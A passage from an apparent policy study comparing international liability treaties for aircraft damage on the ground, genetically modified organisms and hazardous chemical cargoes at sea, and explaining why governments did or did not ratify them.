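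The defenders have better support in international guidance. In 2004 the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops international law, provisionally adopted principles on compensation for cross-border harm. They call for financial security and strict liability for the operator, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Liability and Redress in the Context of Paragraph 2 of Article 14* (2005). The standard elements of liability treaties thus appear in a text meant for activities that no treaty covers. The commission made the principles non-binding to gain wide acceptance, so governments can ignore them.

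Copying a treaty's rules into national law also does little for a downstream state such as Hungary, which still depends on its upstream neighbours to change their laws and enforce its courts' judgments.

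## Aircraft damage on the ground, where industry demand was not enough

Unlike waste traders and mining companies, airlines were for a time unsure whether they could do without a liability treaty. In September 2001 they lost insurance that most of them needed to fly, and by December their trade association was proposing an international cap on their liability, with a fund to pay damages above the cap. Governments adopted two conventions in 2009, but neither is in force.

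### The Rome Conventions

A falling aircraft can kill people who had nothing to do with the flight, and governments tried early to settle who should pay compensation. Only a handful of states ratified the first Rome Convention, of 1933. The second, of 1952, entered into force in 1958. It made the aircraft's operator strictly liable for damage on the ground, up to a cap that rose with the aircraft's weight. The cap was meant "not to hinder the development of international civil air transport", according to the preamble to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952). Compensation for death or injury was limited to 500,000 gold francs per victim, then about $33,000.

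Britain signed the Rome Convention in April 1953, but the minister told Parliament that ratification would need legislation and gave no date (Hansard, 1953). Britain never ratified it. British law makes operators strictly liable for damage on the ground without any cap, so householders could have received less compensation under the convention if a foreign aircraft damaged their homes. By 2003 the convention had 46 member states, but only Italy and Russia were from the G8 group of large economies. *The Rome Convention Re-visited*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, attributes this to a broad view among governments that such liability should have no limit.

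A 1978 protocol raised the limit to 125,000 SDRs per person. It needed only five ratifications but took almost 24 years to get them. Meanwhile, some members of the 1952 convention, including Canada and Australia, left. Australia replaced the convention with a 1999 law that imposes strict liability without a cap.

### Cover withdrawn at seven days' notice

Before 11 September 2001, insurers covered terrorist damage to people and buildings on the ground as a cheap extra, because they expected to pay out little. Their policies allowed them to cancel war-risk cover, which includes terrorism and hijacking, at seven days' notice. After the attacks, they cancelled this cover for third parties worldwide, effective 24 September, according to *Special Group on Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2001), a report by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

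Few airlines could fly without war-risk insurance. Aircraft loans and leases usually require it, and some countries demand it before they let an aircraft in, as the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* explains. Insurers soon offered to restore the policies, but at much higher prices and with lower limits, according to GAO's *Aviation Assistance Programs* (2003), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The usual limit for damage on the ground was now $50 million.

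Governments covered the gap. In the United States, the president signed a law on 22 September that allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to insure airlines against terrorism. European governments gave guarantees, which the European Commission kept extending for short periods. In May 2002 it was about to extend them for the third time, according to Agence Europe's *Public insurance coverage of airlines against risks of "war and terrorism"* (2002). That September the Commission urged governments to end the guarantees by the end of October. European airlines called this "an alarming prospect", Done and Guerrera (2002) reported in the Financial Times. Some governments charged their airlines for the guarantees, others provided them free, and some could not afford to offer any.

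In December 2001 ICAO's special group discussed a longer-term arrangement. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, wanted to cap their liability at a sum they could afford to insure and have an international fund, financed by a surcharge, pay claims above the cap. The group preferred an insurance scheme with government backing, because negotiating a treaty would take too long. One participant pointed out how long governments had needed to set up the oil pollution fund. But the insurance scheme, called Globaltime, needed the support of 51% of ICAO's member states, and only 15% gave it unconditionally.

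ICAO also set up a study group to modernise the 1952 convention and extend it to terrorism. In 2003 the group hoped for a diplomatic conference in 2005, but the conference did not meet until April 2009, in Montreal.

### The two Montreal conventions

The Unlawful Interference Convention covers damage on the ground from hijackings, sabotage and other attacks involving aircraft. Suppose hijackers fly a Boeing 767 into an office district, as they did in New York. The airline is strictly liable, although it is also a victim of the attack, and it must carry insurance. Its liability is capped at between 750,000 and 700 million SDRs, depending on the aircraft's weight. The amounts in the draft came from the EU's rules on compulsory insurance, according to the European Commission (2008). For a 767, which weighs at most about 180 tonnes, the cap is 300 million SDRs, or about $400 million.

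Above the cap, a new International Civil Aviation Compensation Fund would pay up to 3 billion SDRs, or about $4 billion. Airlines would finance it by collecting a levy on passengers and cargo leaving member states on international flights. If the attack caused 5 billion SDRs of damage, the airline's insurer would pay 300 million and the fund 3 billion, leaving 1.7 billion unpaid. Victims could claim the rest from the airline only if they proved that its senior management had intentionally or recklessly contributed to the attack.

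The only other people victims could sue were those who committed, organised or financed the attack. The convention protects aircraft manufacturers, airports and security firms from victims' claims, much as channelling protects nuclear suppliers. An airline that had paid compensation could still seek a contribution from some of them, but not from a manufacturer that had met the mandatory design rules.

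The drafters also prepared for another collapse of the insurance market. If member states decided that cover had become unavailable, or too expensive for airlines to keep flying, the fund could take over the airlines' own share of liability for future attacks, as governments had done in 2001.

The General Risks Convention, adopted on the same day, covers ordinary accidents and has no fund.

| | Unlawful Interference Convention | General Risks Convention |
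|---|---|---|
| Cause of damage | Hijacking, sabotage and other attacks | Ordinary accidents |
| Airline's strict liability | Up to a cap based on weight | Up to the same cap |
| When the airline owes more | Victims prove intent or recklessness by senior management, and the fund's limit is exhausted | Always, unless the airline proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame |
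| Compensation fund | Up to 3 billion SDRs | None |
| Victims' claims against manufacturers | Barred | Allowed |
| Needed for entry into force | 35 states with 750 million departing passengers a year | 35 states |
| Ratifications | 10 | 12 |

The thresholds and ratifications come from the depositary's lists, ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009) and *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009). The latest ratification on either list is Ghana's, in June 2018. Seven of the ten states that have ratified the Unlawful Interference Convention are African, and the other three are Ecuador, Kuwait and Montenegro.

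The passenger threshold is even further from being met than the threshold for the number of states. The declared figures, which do not yet include Gabon's small market, add up to about 13.4 million passengers, less than 2% of the 750 million needed. If 35 states of the same average size joined, together they would have about 50 million passengers.

The passenger threshold makes sense for the same reason as the cargo threshold in the HNS Convention. Collecting 3 billion SDRs in one year would cost each passenger 4 SDRs (a little over $5) if there were 750 million of them, but about $300 if there were only 13.4 million. The threshold does not explain why so few states have ratified, however, because the General Risks Convention has no such condition and has almost as few ratifications.

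### Insurance returned before the treaty arrived

Airlines' need for a treaty had eased by 2009. Airlines worldwide paid about $1 billion a year in premiums before the attacks, $4 billion afterwards and about $2 billion by 2006, according to an insurance broker interviewed in PropertyCasualty360's *Broker Pushes for Federal Aviation Cover* (2006). He attributed the fall to new investors in aviation insurance, some of whom the American government's programme had attracted.

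American airlines had an especially good deal, because the FAA covered their losses from the first dollar and the law capped its premiums. In January 2014 the FAA insured 44 airlines, which accounted for 99% of American carriers' passenger traffic. As private cover became cheaper, 17 of them left between April and August that year, and the rest carried only about 4% of the traffic. The programme stopped selling this insurance in December 2014, and the FAA's *Aviation Insurance* says that airlines can buy it commercially.

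Insurers could still withdraw cover again after another attack. Members of ICAO's special group warned in 2001 that any new attack would bring another cancellation within seven days. A 2012 European Union study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that insurers still limited their cover for terrorist damage to third parties and that a major attack could reduce the cover available. No attack on that scale has occurred since 2001, so these predictions have not been tested.

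If one did, rich governments could repeat what they did in 2001. The US law passed that September took effect two days before the insurers' cancellation. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and created a public fund that paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. Congress improvised this national version of the later treaty in eleven days. In 2014 the US administration asked for permanent authority to insure airlines for 90 days after a widespread cancellation. The FAA now has no authority to sell such cover, so Congress would have to act again.

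It's less certain that governments stayed out of the treaty for this reason. Most of the states that ratified it would struggle to guarantee billions of dollars of cover for their airlines, which gives the idea some support. Kuwait, which could afford to, is an exception.

The guarantees also turned out to cost the government little. By July 2014 the FAA's insurance fund had accumulated about $2.2 billion, while its claims since the attacks came to just over $10 million. Most of that was for one small airliner, which a fugitive employee had driven into parked cars and a terminal building. The FAA warned that its premiums were too low for the risk, and a single large attack could have emptied the fund. But the American government had not recently suffered a loss that a treaty would have prevented.

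### Large aviation states and national law

No EU member has signed either convention, nor have the United States, China or Japan. The Unlawful Interference Convention cannot reach the passenger threshold it needs to enter into force unless some of the largest aviation markets join.

These states would have had to change their laws in opposite directions. Britain would have had to cap a liability that its own law leaves unlimited, which is also why it had stayed out of the Rome Convention. In the United States and Japan, victims had to prove that an airline was at fault, so the treaty would have made airlines liable for attacks they could not have prevented. The European Commission had once seen insufficient grounds for strict liability for terrorism, although some member states later saw benefits in common rules. The large states' passengers would also have paid most of the levy. These are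 all plausible reasons for the large states to have stayed out, but it is unclear which reasons mattered most to each government.

### How well the treaty suited the airlines

The text of the Unlawful Interference Convention gave airlines what they had requested in 2001, a liability cap and a fund above it. By the time of the conference, many airlines no longer wanted it. IATA (2009) was still in the talks, but other airline associations had already left them, considering them fatally flawed. In its opening remarks, IATA told the delegates that it did not want its silence to encourage them to adopt "an unratifiable convention".

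IATA argued that terrorists attack states, so states should bear more of the cost. Under the draft, governments would instead have paid almost nothing, and tickets would have carried a new charge. The draft would also have made airlines liable in countries where they were not already, and taken away most of their rights to recover money from others at fault. IATA had asked its members to think of the treaty as an insurance policy they had to buy. Some replied that their own security made an attack so unlikely that the policy was not worth its price. Others could not afford it during a recession that had helped bankrupt about forty airlines in a year.

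Above all, IATA wanted a liability cap that courts could almost never break. Without one, it expected most airlines to oppose ratification and preferred to leave the matter to national law. It saw no need for the General Risks Convention.

It defended the cap by arguing that unlimited liability is worth little to victims if the attack has already bankrupted the airline, so they would do better with insurance and a fund. That is probably true for most airlines, but some of the security firms and airports that victims could no longer sue might have been able to pay. Manufacturers and aircraft lessors were also protected from lawsuits but did not pay the levy, so the treaty suited them better than it suited the airlines.

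The final text came close to the cap IATA had asked for, with an exception only for intent or recklessness by senior management, but it kept the levy. IATA had warned that airlines would not see the treaty as a "gift" even with the amendments it proposed.

The case therefore shows that industry support for a treaty can fade quickly, not that a treaty can fail while that support is firm. In late 2001 airlines feared being grounded, and most governments did not want to keep guaranteeing their insurance. By the time delegates adopted a treaty, more than seven years later, neither concern was pressing. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, by contrast, governments adopted the first tanker convention in less than three years, and further spills kept coastal states aware of why they wanted it.

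ICAO, too, appears to have lost interest. In May 2010 its Council decided to invite the Assembly to urge ratification of both conventions. ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026) lists the treaties that the Assembly currently promotes. The list includes even protocols on the Arabic and Chinese texts of aviation's founding treaty, but neither of the 2009 conventions.

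## Genetically modified organisms and a treaty that left liability to national law

The aviation treaties offered airlines a liability cap and a fund, but too few states ratified them for them to take effect. A 2010 treaty on genetically modified organisms has been in force since 2018. It has no fund, no compulsory insurance and no common rule on compensating victims.

### A promise to write the rules later

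The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, regulates trade in "living modified organisms", mainly genetically modified (GM) seeds and grain. An importing country can assess a new kind of GM seed before the first shipment and refuse it. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2001 survey of liability treaties, the negotiators considered the question of who should pay if such an organism did harm urgent, but could not agree on the details.

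Negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety postponed the question of liability. Article 27 required the protocol's members to start a process at their first meeting for drawing up "international rules and procedures" on liability, and to try to finish within four years. The article did not settle what the rules would contain or whether they would be binding.

The main division was between importing and exporting countries. In 2008 more than 70% of GM crop production took place in North America and a few Latin American countries, according to Friends of the Earth International's *Corporations threaten biotech talks*. African governments, which expected mainly to import, wanted binding rules that made companies liable to victims, and a compensation fund to back them. Exporting countries wanted neither. Poorer countries thought that without binding rules they had little chance of winning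 a claim against a biotechnology company, according to a press report from the time, republished by the campaign site GMWatch as *Agreement in principle on liability*.

Seed companies feared unlimited claims. Seeds reproduce, and farmers in a dozen countries may grow the same variety, whereas a tanker can spill only the oil on board.

The members first met in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004 and set up a working group. That October, experts met in Montreal to list scenarios in which a modified organism might cause damage, as the Convention on Biological Diversity reported in 2005. Unlike the tanker negotiators, who had started with a wreck and a clean-up bill, the biosafety experts largely had to imagine the accidents, and a government that found their scenarios far-fetched had little reason to pay for a remedy.

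The four years ended with a meeting in Bonn in May 2008, where governments agreed on a treaty only in principle. A smaller group kept negotiating in Mexico City, twice in Kuala Lumpur and then in Nagoya, Japan, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2010). Governments adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on 15 October 2010, four days after the Nagoya session.

### Orders to repair nature, national law for victims

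Suppose an imported GM grass spreads into a wetland and crowds out the native plants. It also spreads into a neighbouring organic farm, and the farmer can no longer sell his crop as organic. The Supplementary Protocol treats these two losses very differently.

For the wetland, the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2011) requires each member to have a public authority identify the operator that caused the damage, evaluate the damage and decide what the operator must do. The operator must restore the wetland to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. If that is impossible, the operator must replace what was lost, on the same site or elsewhere. The authority can also do the work itself and charge the operator. If damage is likely, the operator must act to prevent it.

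Damage has to be significant, as well as measurable or otherwise observable, so a few stray plants would not qualify. Relevant factors include whether the ecosystem will recover naturally within a reasonable time and how much the change reduces the goods and services it provides.

The treaty defines an "operator" as anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and lets national law choose the developer, exporter, importer, carrier or permit holder as the liable party. The nuclear conventions, by contrast, specify a single liable party themselves.

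Article 12 offers the organic farmer much less. It requires members to aim for "adequate" civil liability rules on injury and property damage, but they can comply by continuing to apply their existing law or by writing new rules based on either strict liability or fault. This weak duty covers only losses associated with damage to biodiversity, so it might not help a farmer whose only complaint is a lower price.

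Most of the other standard parts of a liability convention are optional or missing. A member may cap the costs it recovers from operators and add any exemptions it sees fit. Members "retain the right" to require insurance or other financial security, a right they already had, but must use it consistently with their other international obligations. Without such a requirement, an importer ordered to restore a wetland could be bankrupt and unable to pay for the work. The treaty also doesn't oblige members to enforce each other's orders or judgments, so an authority may have trouble collecting from a developer abroad.

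The importing countries got a study of how a fund or insurance might work, rather than an actual fund. Faure (2021), a specialist in liability and insurance law, wrote the study, titled *Study on Financial Security Mechanisms under the Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*. He knew of no true risk-sharing scheme for damage from modified organisms, and his annex gives examples of insurers that exclude such risks.

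### Members and absent exporters

The Supplementary Protocol needed 40 ratifications, twice as many as the Basel Protocol on hazardous waste needed. It entered into force on 5 March 2018 with 41 parties, according to the research institute IISD (2018). These were 40 states and the European Union, whose ratification does not count towards the required 40. More states have joined since, but its parties are still a minority of the Cartagena Protocol's more than 170 members.

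The treaty's members include the European Union and Japan, two of the largest buyers of GM grain, but not the United States, Canada or Argentina, three of the largest exporters. Only members of the Cartagena Protocol can join, and none of these exporters has ratified it.

The absence of exporting countries harms this treaty less than the absence of waste exporters harms the Basel Protocol. A member must apply its own rules to organisms from non-members too, so an importing country can ratify without waiting for the exporters. It could have passed the same rules without a treaty, but the treaty may help it answer a complaint that the rules are a disguised barrier to trade.

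Joining required especially little legal change from EU countries, which accounted for many of the first 40 ratifications. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive already gave their authorities similar powers, including over damage from GM organisms.

### The companies' Compact

BASF, Bayer CropScience, Dow AgroSciences, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta brought their own scheme, the Compact, to the Bonn meeting in 2008. *Liability & Redress*, from their trade association CropLife International, describes it as a binding contract among the six companies. It took effect in September 2010, a month before governments adopted their treaty, according to Technology Networks' *Plant Science Industry Establishes The Compact* (2010). Mergers have since reduced the six companies to four.

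Under the November version of *The Compact* (2010), each company agrees in advance to arbitrate if a government claims that one of the company's organisms has damaged biodiversity. The company may have to pay even if it took reasonable care. The government can then enforce any award under the New York Convention, the treaty on foreign arbitral awards, which nearly all trading nations have joined. The Compact could therefore help a government collect from a company in the United States, which the Supplementary Protocol does not do.

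Winning the award would be hard because the government needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The drafters justified this standard by citing the Trail Smelter arbitration. The government must establish what the ecosystem was like before the damage, using data from the previous 25 years and published, peer-reviewed methods. It must also show that the damage resulted directly from the genetic modification. Changes that a conventional version of the crop would also have caused do not count.

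The damage must be severe enough that a species, or another species that depends on it, can no longer sustain itself in the long run or has lost the range or habitat it needs. Modified genes in a wild plant are not enough by themselves. The company can also reduce, and possibly eliminate, what it owes by proving that the damage matches a risk described in an assessment the government accepted when it approved the organism.

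| | Supplementary Protocol | Compact, 2010 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts against the company | National authority | Government, through arbitration |
| Damage covered | Significant harm to biodiversity | Loss of a species' long-term viability, range or habitat |
| Proof of cause | As national law requires | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Cap per incident | Optional | 30 million SDRs for restoration, 15 million for compensation alone |
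| Ability to pay | Members may require security | Companies must demonstrate it |
| Injury and lost income | Left to national law | Excluded |

The caps come to about $40 million and $20 million. Total awards over a single organism cannot exceed 150 million SDRs, or about $200 million. There is no fund, and each company pays only for its own share of the damage. If restoring a habitat cost 20 million SDRs and the arbitrators attributed a quarter of the damage to farmers who had ignored the planting instructions, the company would owe 15 million SDRs.

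### A rival to the treaty or a faster remedy

CropLife International said the effort began because people kept asking its members, "If your products are so safe, why don't you stand behind them?" In the academic literature, Faure adds that insurers were reluctant to cover harm to biodiversity, so the companies had to make their own arrangement.

Critics thought the companies wanted to avoid a treaty. EcoNexus' *Biotech Companies COMPACTing their responsibilties*, a briefing from a research group critical of GM crops, complained that the six companies were still lobbying for the Compact four years after first presenting it, while denying ever wanting to obstruct the treaty. The press report on GMWatch gives the critics some support. It cites German politician Ursula Heinen as saying that the leading companies had wanted a voluntary agreement instead of binding rules and dropped that demand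 in Bonn.

The companies seem to have first offered the Compact as a substitute for binding rules and then, by 2010, as a supplement to them, at least on paper. The Compact's text states that it cannot replace rules adopted under Article 27, and it leaves governments free to sue elsewhere, though not to collect twice for the same damage. Oil companies, by contrast, had presented their agreements as temporary from the start. It is unclear whether the offer weakened the treaty. The treaty's final text contains neither a fund nor binding civil liability, but exporting governments opposed both for their own reasons.

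The Compact is faster, at least according to its timetable. Its director has 20 days to pass a claim to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. A commissioner then has 120 days to check it, the company 60 days to answer, and the two sides 90 days to try to settle. Arbitration could therefore begin after about ten months if nobody needed more time. By comparison, the Indonesian seaweed farmers waited thirteen years for their settlement over the Montara oil spill.

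The timetable helps only a government that can meet the burden of proof, and the poorer countries that most wanted liability rules are likely to have the least ecological data. Even a government that wins must normally pay half the cost of the arbitration, but the least developed countries, small island states and the countries richest in species can recover their costs if they win.

There is no public record of any claim under the Compact. A claim that settled early might have stayed secret under its confidentiality rules, but a government with a case strong enough to meet the Compact's conditions would probably have publicized the damage.

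### The claims that did arise

The large claims since 2000 have been about lost sales. In 2006, traces of an unapproved GM rice developed by Bayer were found in American supplies, and foreign buyers restricted imports. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 American growers, nearly nineteen times the Compact's cap for one incident. Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion after China turned away shipments because of a GM maize that Syngenta had sold to American farmers and China had not yet approved.

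Smaller claimants have done less well. In Western Australia, the farmer Steve Marsh lost his organic certification for most of his land after GM canola blew in from a neighbour's farm. He sued the neighbour, lost in 2014, and lost again on appeal.

All these claims went through national courts under ordinary law. Neither the Supplementary Protocol nor the Compact would have covered them, because none concerned damage to biodiversity. The largest losses fell on farmers in an exporting country, whereas the negotiators had mainly considered harm in importing countries. Faure found a similar mismatch in the research, which deals mostly with farmers whose crops have mixed with GM varieties.

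The six companies stated in the Compact that 25 years of biotechnology had produced no scientifically verified case of their organisms damaging biodiversity. They had an interest in saying so, and they defined damage strictly, but there has been no prominent compensation claim for such damage.

### What governments gave up to get ratifications

The Supplementary Protocol, which required the least of governments, reached 40 ratifications in a little over seven years. The Basel Protocol and the Lugano Convention required much more, and still have not reached their far lower thresholds for entry into force.

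Light duties are probably only part of the explanation. The EU's existing directive gave European governments a head start, and GM crops were a far more prominent political issue than waste shipments. Companies also had some reason to tolerate a treaty, since importing countries could refuse their seeds. The secretariat's introduction to the text calls the treaty a "confidence-building measure" for biotechnology, and a commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) presents it as a bridge between the industry's economic priorities and governments' wish to hold companies accountable.

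The treaty's defenders can also point out that it allows no reservations and that every member must empower an authority to order repairs, which some countries' laws may not have required before. A modest treaty can also be strengthened later, as the tanker system was when governments raised its limits. But that system had strict liability and compulsory insurance from the start. Adding either to the Supplementary Protocol would reopen the dispute that took governments a decade to settle.

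The case therefore shows that governments will ratify a liability treaty for a new technology, even one that the industry did not need, if the treaty requires little of them. It is not evidence that they would accept binding civil liability. A farmer like Steve Marsh would have gained no new right to compensation if his government had ratified the treaty, unless the government had also chosen to change its own law. The drafters of a framework treaty on AI might face the same trade-off between stronger content and more ratifications.

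## Chemical cargoes at sea, ratified after thirty years

Governments ratified the treaty on genetically modified organisms partly because it required little of them. The HNS Convention, which covers chemicals, gases and other hazardous and noxious substances carried as cargo by ships, requires much more. It copies strict liability, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund from the tanker conventions. States failed to agree on it in 1984, adopted it in 1996 and rewrote it in 2010. On 29 May 2026 they met its conditions for entry into force. It takes effect on 29 November 2027, fifty years after the IMO's Legal Committee gave the subject its "highest priority".

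### The conference that failed

The draft sent to a London conference in April 1984 would have made both the shipowner and the shipper, the company that sends the cargo, strictly liable. The shipowner would have paid first, and the shipper would have covered the rest up to a further limit. Both would have needed insurance.

Schuda (1992) reports in *The International Maritime Organization and the Draft Convention on Liability and Compensation* that shipowners and shippers each argued that the other controlled the danger. Shipowners blamed the nature of the chemicals and the way shippers packed them. Shippers answered that ships usually run aground or collide because of how their crews sail them. Insurers warned that there was no market for insuring shippers' liability.

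Delegates also struggled to define the shipper. One oil company often pumps, transports and refines the same crude, but a chemical cargo may involve a manufacturer, a freight forwarder, a trader and a buyer. One ship may also carry consignments for many of these parties.

The draft covered only 45 substances, and only when shipped in bulk. Many delegations wanted to add packaged goods. Rough seas had washed 16 tons of weedkiller off the deck of the Danish ship *Dana Optima*, and a company could have avoided the treaty by shipping its chemicals in drums. Opponents replied that packaged goods would add several hundred substances to the list and extend the treaty to most of the world's cargo ships.

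The same conference also had to raise the limits of the tanker conventions, and delegates dropped the HNS draft after about a week. It was the first time an IMO conference had failed to adopt a treaty put before it. Schuda attributes the failure partly to the crowded timetable and the lack of a recent disaster.

Governments tried again although there had still been no major disaster to respond to. The lawyer Rosalie Balkin writes in the *Australian Year Book of International Law* that the treaty, unlike the tanker conventions, was made in anticipation of accidents. Some European delegations warned that they would turn to the European Community if the IMO failed again. Delegates from 73 countries met in 1996 and adopted the convention on 3 May.

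The 1996 text replaced the shipper's liability with a fund to which cargo receivers would contribute. This meant that shippers no longer needed insurance and victims didn't have to identify the shipper. The text covered packaged goods, and its list of substances came from existing IMO rules.

The delegates still had to agree on which cargoes would be subject to levies. Coal is shipped in such large volumes that its receivers feared enormous levies for accidents with far more dangerous substances. Australia, Canada and New Zealand suggested that coal receivers should pay only for coal accidents. After heavy lobbying, the conference left coal out altogether.

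### What the shipowner and the fund would pay

Suppose a chemical tanker of 20,000 gross tons explodes in a member state's harbour. Its registered owner is strictly liable up to 10 million SDRs for the first 2,000 tons and 1,500 SDRs for each further ton:

10,000,000 + 1,500 × 18,000 = 37 million SDRs,

or about $53 million. Victims can claim this directly from the owner's insurer. If the explosion caused 150 million SDRs of damage, the HNS Fund would pay the other 113 million. Together, the owner and the fund pay at most 250 million SDRs per incident.

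For ships above 50,000 tons, the owner's limit rises more slowly, up to a maximum of 100 million SDRs. The limits are 15% higher if packaged goods caused any of the damage. The table applies the rates in IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018).

| Ship's gross tonnage | Owner's limit, bulk cargo (million SDRs) | Owner's limit, packaged cargo (million SDRs) | Most the fund can add after a bulk cargo accident (million SDRs) |
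|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 11.5 | 240 |
| 20,000 | 37 | 42.6 | 213 |
| 50,000 | 82 | 94.3 | 168 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | 150 |

If claims exceed 250 million SDRs, those for deaths and injuries have priority for up to two-thirds of the money. If claims totalled 400 million, including 100 million for deaths and injuries, the death and injury claimants would receive the full amount they were owed and the others would receive half. The fund also pays if the owner is insolvent or exempt from liability, or if nobody can identify the ship.

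Companies that receive bulk cargo finance the fund, but only after an accident has produced claims. For most chemicals, a company contributes only if it receives more than 20,000 tonnes a year. Oil, liquefied natural gas (LNG) and liquefied petroleum gas will have separate accounts once member states receive enough of each. Each account will pay only for accidents involving its own cargo, so a chemical importer will not have to pay for a gas explosion.

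### What stopped the 1996 text

To run the oil fund, a government has to identify the refineries and terminals that receive large amounts of oil. The HNS Convention covers more than 2,000 substances, according to IMO (2026), and these go to many more kinds of business. A storage company may take delivery of a chemical that belongs to a customer, who may already have sold it to someone else.

Packaged goods made this much worse because, under the 1996 text, their receivers also had to contribute, so governments would have had to trace drums and containers of hundreds of substances. The 2010 protocol exempted packaged goods from contributions but still covered the people they harmed. In return, it raised the shipowner's liability limit for packaged goods. The fund, financed only by receivers of bulk cargo, pays for any damage above that limit.

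Under the 1996 text, the company that held title to an LNG cargo had to contribute. That company might be a trader in a country outside the convention, where no member could make it do so. The protocol charges the receiver instead, unless the titleholder has agreed to pay. If the titleholder then defaults, the receiver is liable.

**Missing reports** were the third obstacle. Member states failed to report how much contributing cargo they received, which they had to do on joining and every year afterwards. Without those figures, the IMO could not have known whether the members had enough cargo to bring the treaty into force, and the fund would not have known whom to bill. Under the protocol, a state can join only if it submits a report, and the IMO suspends any state that later stops reporting. Once the convention is in force, the fund will compensate victims in a state with overdue reports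 only for deaths and injuries until the reports are up to date. The state must also repay any money the fund loses because of the missing reports.

The convention lets each state define "receiver" in its own law, as long as the definition doesn't substantially change the total cargo the state reports. A government can therefore adapt the rules to the records its ports already keep.

The protocol made reporting easier but also made it a condition of joining. A government now had to pass a law, find the companies and collect a year of data before it could ratify. In *The HNS Convention* (2026), the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, says governments remained slow after 2010 because of this work. Germany signed the protocol in October 2011 and ratified it in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention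 on Liability and Compensation*.

### Why each state waited for others

To enter into force, the convention needed twelve member states, four of them with large fleets, that together received 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo a year. The first eight members easily met the fleet requirement, since five of them had large enough fleets. The cargo requirement was harder to meet because those eight together received little more than half the necessary tonnage.

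A state that joined early had to run its reporting system every year, and its victims gained nothing until enough other states had joined. It could also put its own ports at a disadvantage. Suppose that the convention was in force with the Netherlands as a member but not Belgium, and the fund had to raise 113 million SDRs after an explosion. Spread evenly over the minimum 40 million tonnes, that is about 2.8 SDRs, or $4, a tonne. A company that had landed 100,000 tonnes at Rotterdam would owe about $400,000. A competitor that had used Antwerp would owe nothing. (Actual levies would vary with the kind of cargo.)

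Importers were unlikely to switch ports over a charge of this size, which would arise only after a serious accident. But a transport ministry still had to explain to its own companies why they should pay when companies in neighbouring countries did not, and it had no deadline to act.

The cargo threshold made the Netherlands and its neighbours especially important. Rotterdam alone receives more than 30,000 ships a year, many carrying oil or chemicals.

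### How four governments ratified together

The Dutch infrastructure ministry invited officials from Belgium, France and Germany to The Hague in December 2019, where the four governments agreed to coordinate their ratifications (IOPC Funds, *Coordination meeting on ratification of the HNS Convention*, 2020). In 2020 the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany committed to ratifying at the same time. France ratified without them in October 2023, and Sweden later joined the group.

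The three governments wanted "a more equitable sharing of the costs of contributions", according to IOPC Funds' *Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet to discuss progress towards ratification* (2024). It describes another meeting in The Hague, in January 2024, which dealt mainly with how to report every cargo that companies received. French officials explained the reporting system France had built before ratifying.

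Staff of the IOPC Funds, the body that runs the oil compensation funds, attended both meetings. The 2010 conference had asked the organisation to prepare the new fund, so it had a reason to keep encouraging governments to ratify. It held a workshop with the IMO in May 2024, which 57 states attended. It also built the HNS Finder, a searchable database of the covered substances, and commissioned an online reporting system.

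In October 2024 Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden promised in a joint paper to deposit their ratifications in early summer 2025 (IOPC Funds, *2010 HNS Convention*, 2024). They repeated the commitment in April 2025 but missed the date. In July the director of the IOPC Funds, Gaute Sivertsen, wrote to all four asking for a new timeline (IOPC Funds, 2025). That November the four countries and Finland told the IMO Assembly that they planned to ratify at the Legal Committee's next session "to ensure a level playing field" (IMO and IOPC Funds, *Facilitation of the Entry into Force and Harmonized Interpretation*, 2026).

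On 14 April 2026 Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their documents together in London. Finland was not ready and followed on 30 June.

The convention needed twelve member states and had eight until four more joined in April. The twelve members then had until 31 May to report their cargo for 2025. The total came to 49,484,117 tonnes, according to IOPC Funds, so the IMO could start the eighteen-month countdown to entry into force.

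### What moved the governments

EU members needed the Council's authorisation to ratify the convention because it contains rules on courts and judgments, an area in which they had given up part of their power to make treaties by themselves. The European Commission proposed this authorisation in June 2015, and the Council granted it in April 2017. The Council also urged members to deposit their ratifications by 6 May 2021 if possible, according to a German bill in the Bundestag.

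The authorisation was necessary, but it cannot explain when each country ratified. Denmark ratified in 2018, while Estonia missed the target date by eight months and France by more than two years. Germany's parliament passed the law approving the treaty two weeks after the target date (Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu dem Protokoll vom 30. April 2010 zum Internationalen Übereinkommen* (2021)), but the government did not deposit its ratification until almost five years later. Parliamentary opposition therefore cannot explain that delay.

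The EU had written its own directive instead of joining the Lugano Convention on dangerous activities. But it endorsed the worldwide treaty on chemical cargoes, so EU governments had no European alternative to wait for.

New fuels gave the treaty's supporters another argument. Ships are likely to carry far more ammonia, hydrogen and LNG as countries replace coal and oil, and the IMO and the IOPC Funds told governments that this would increase the risk to coastal states. The convention covers these substances only as cargo. The insurer West P&I points out that national law would apply if a ship leaked ammonia it was burning as fuel. In their joint paper of 2024, the four governments referred to a gap in the rules on compensation and to the heavy traffic in hazardous substances across their borders, but did not mention new fuels.

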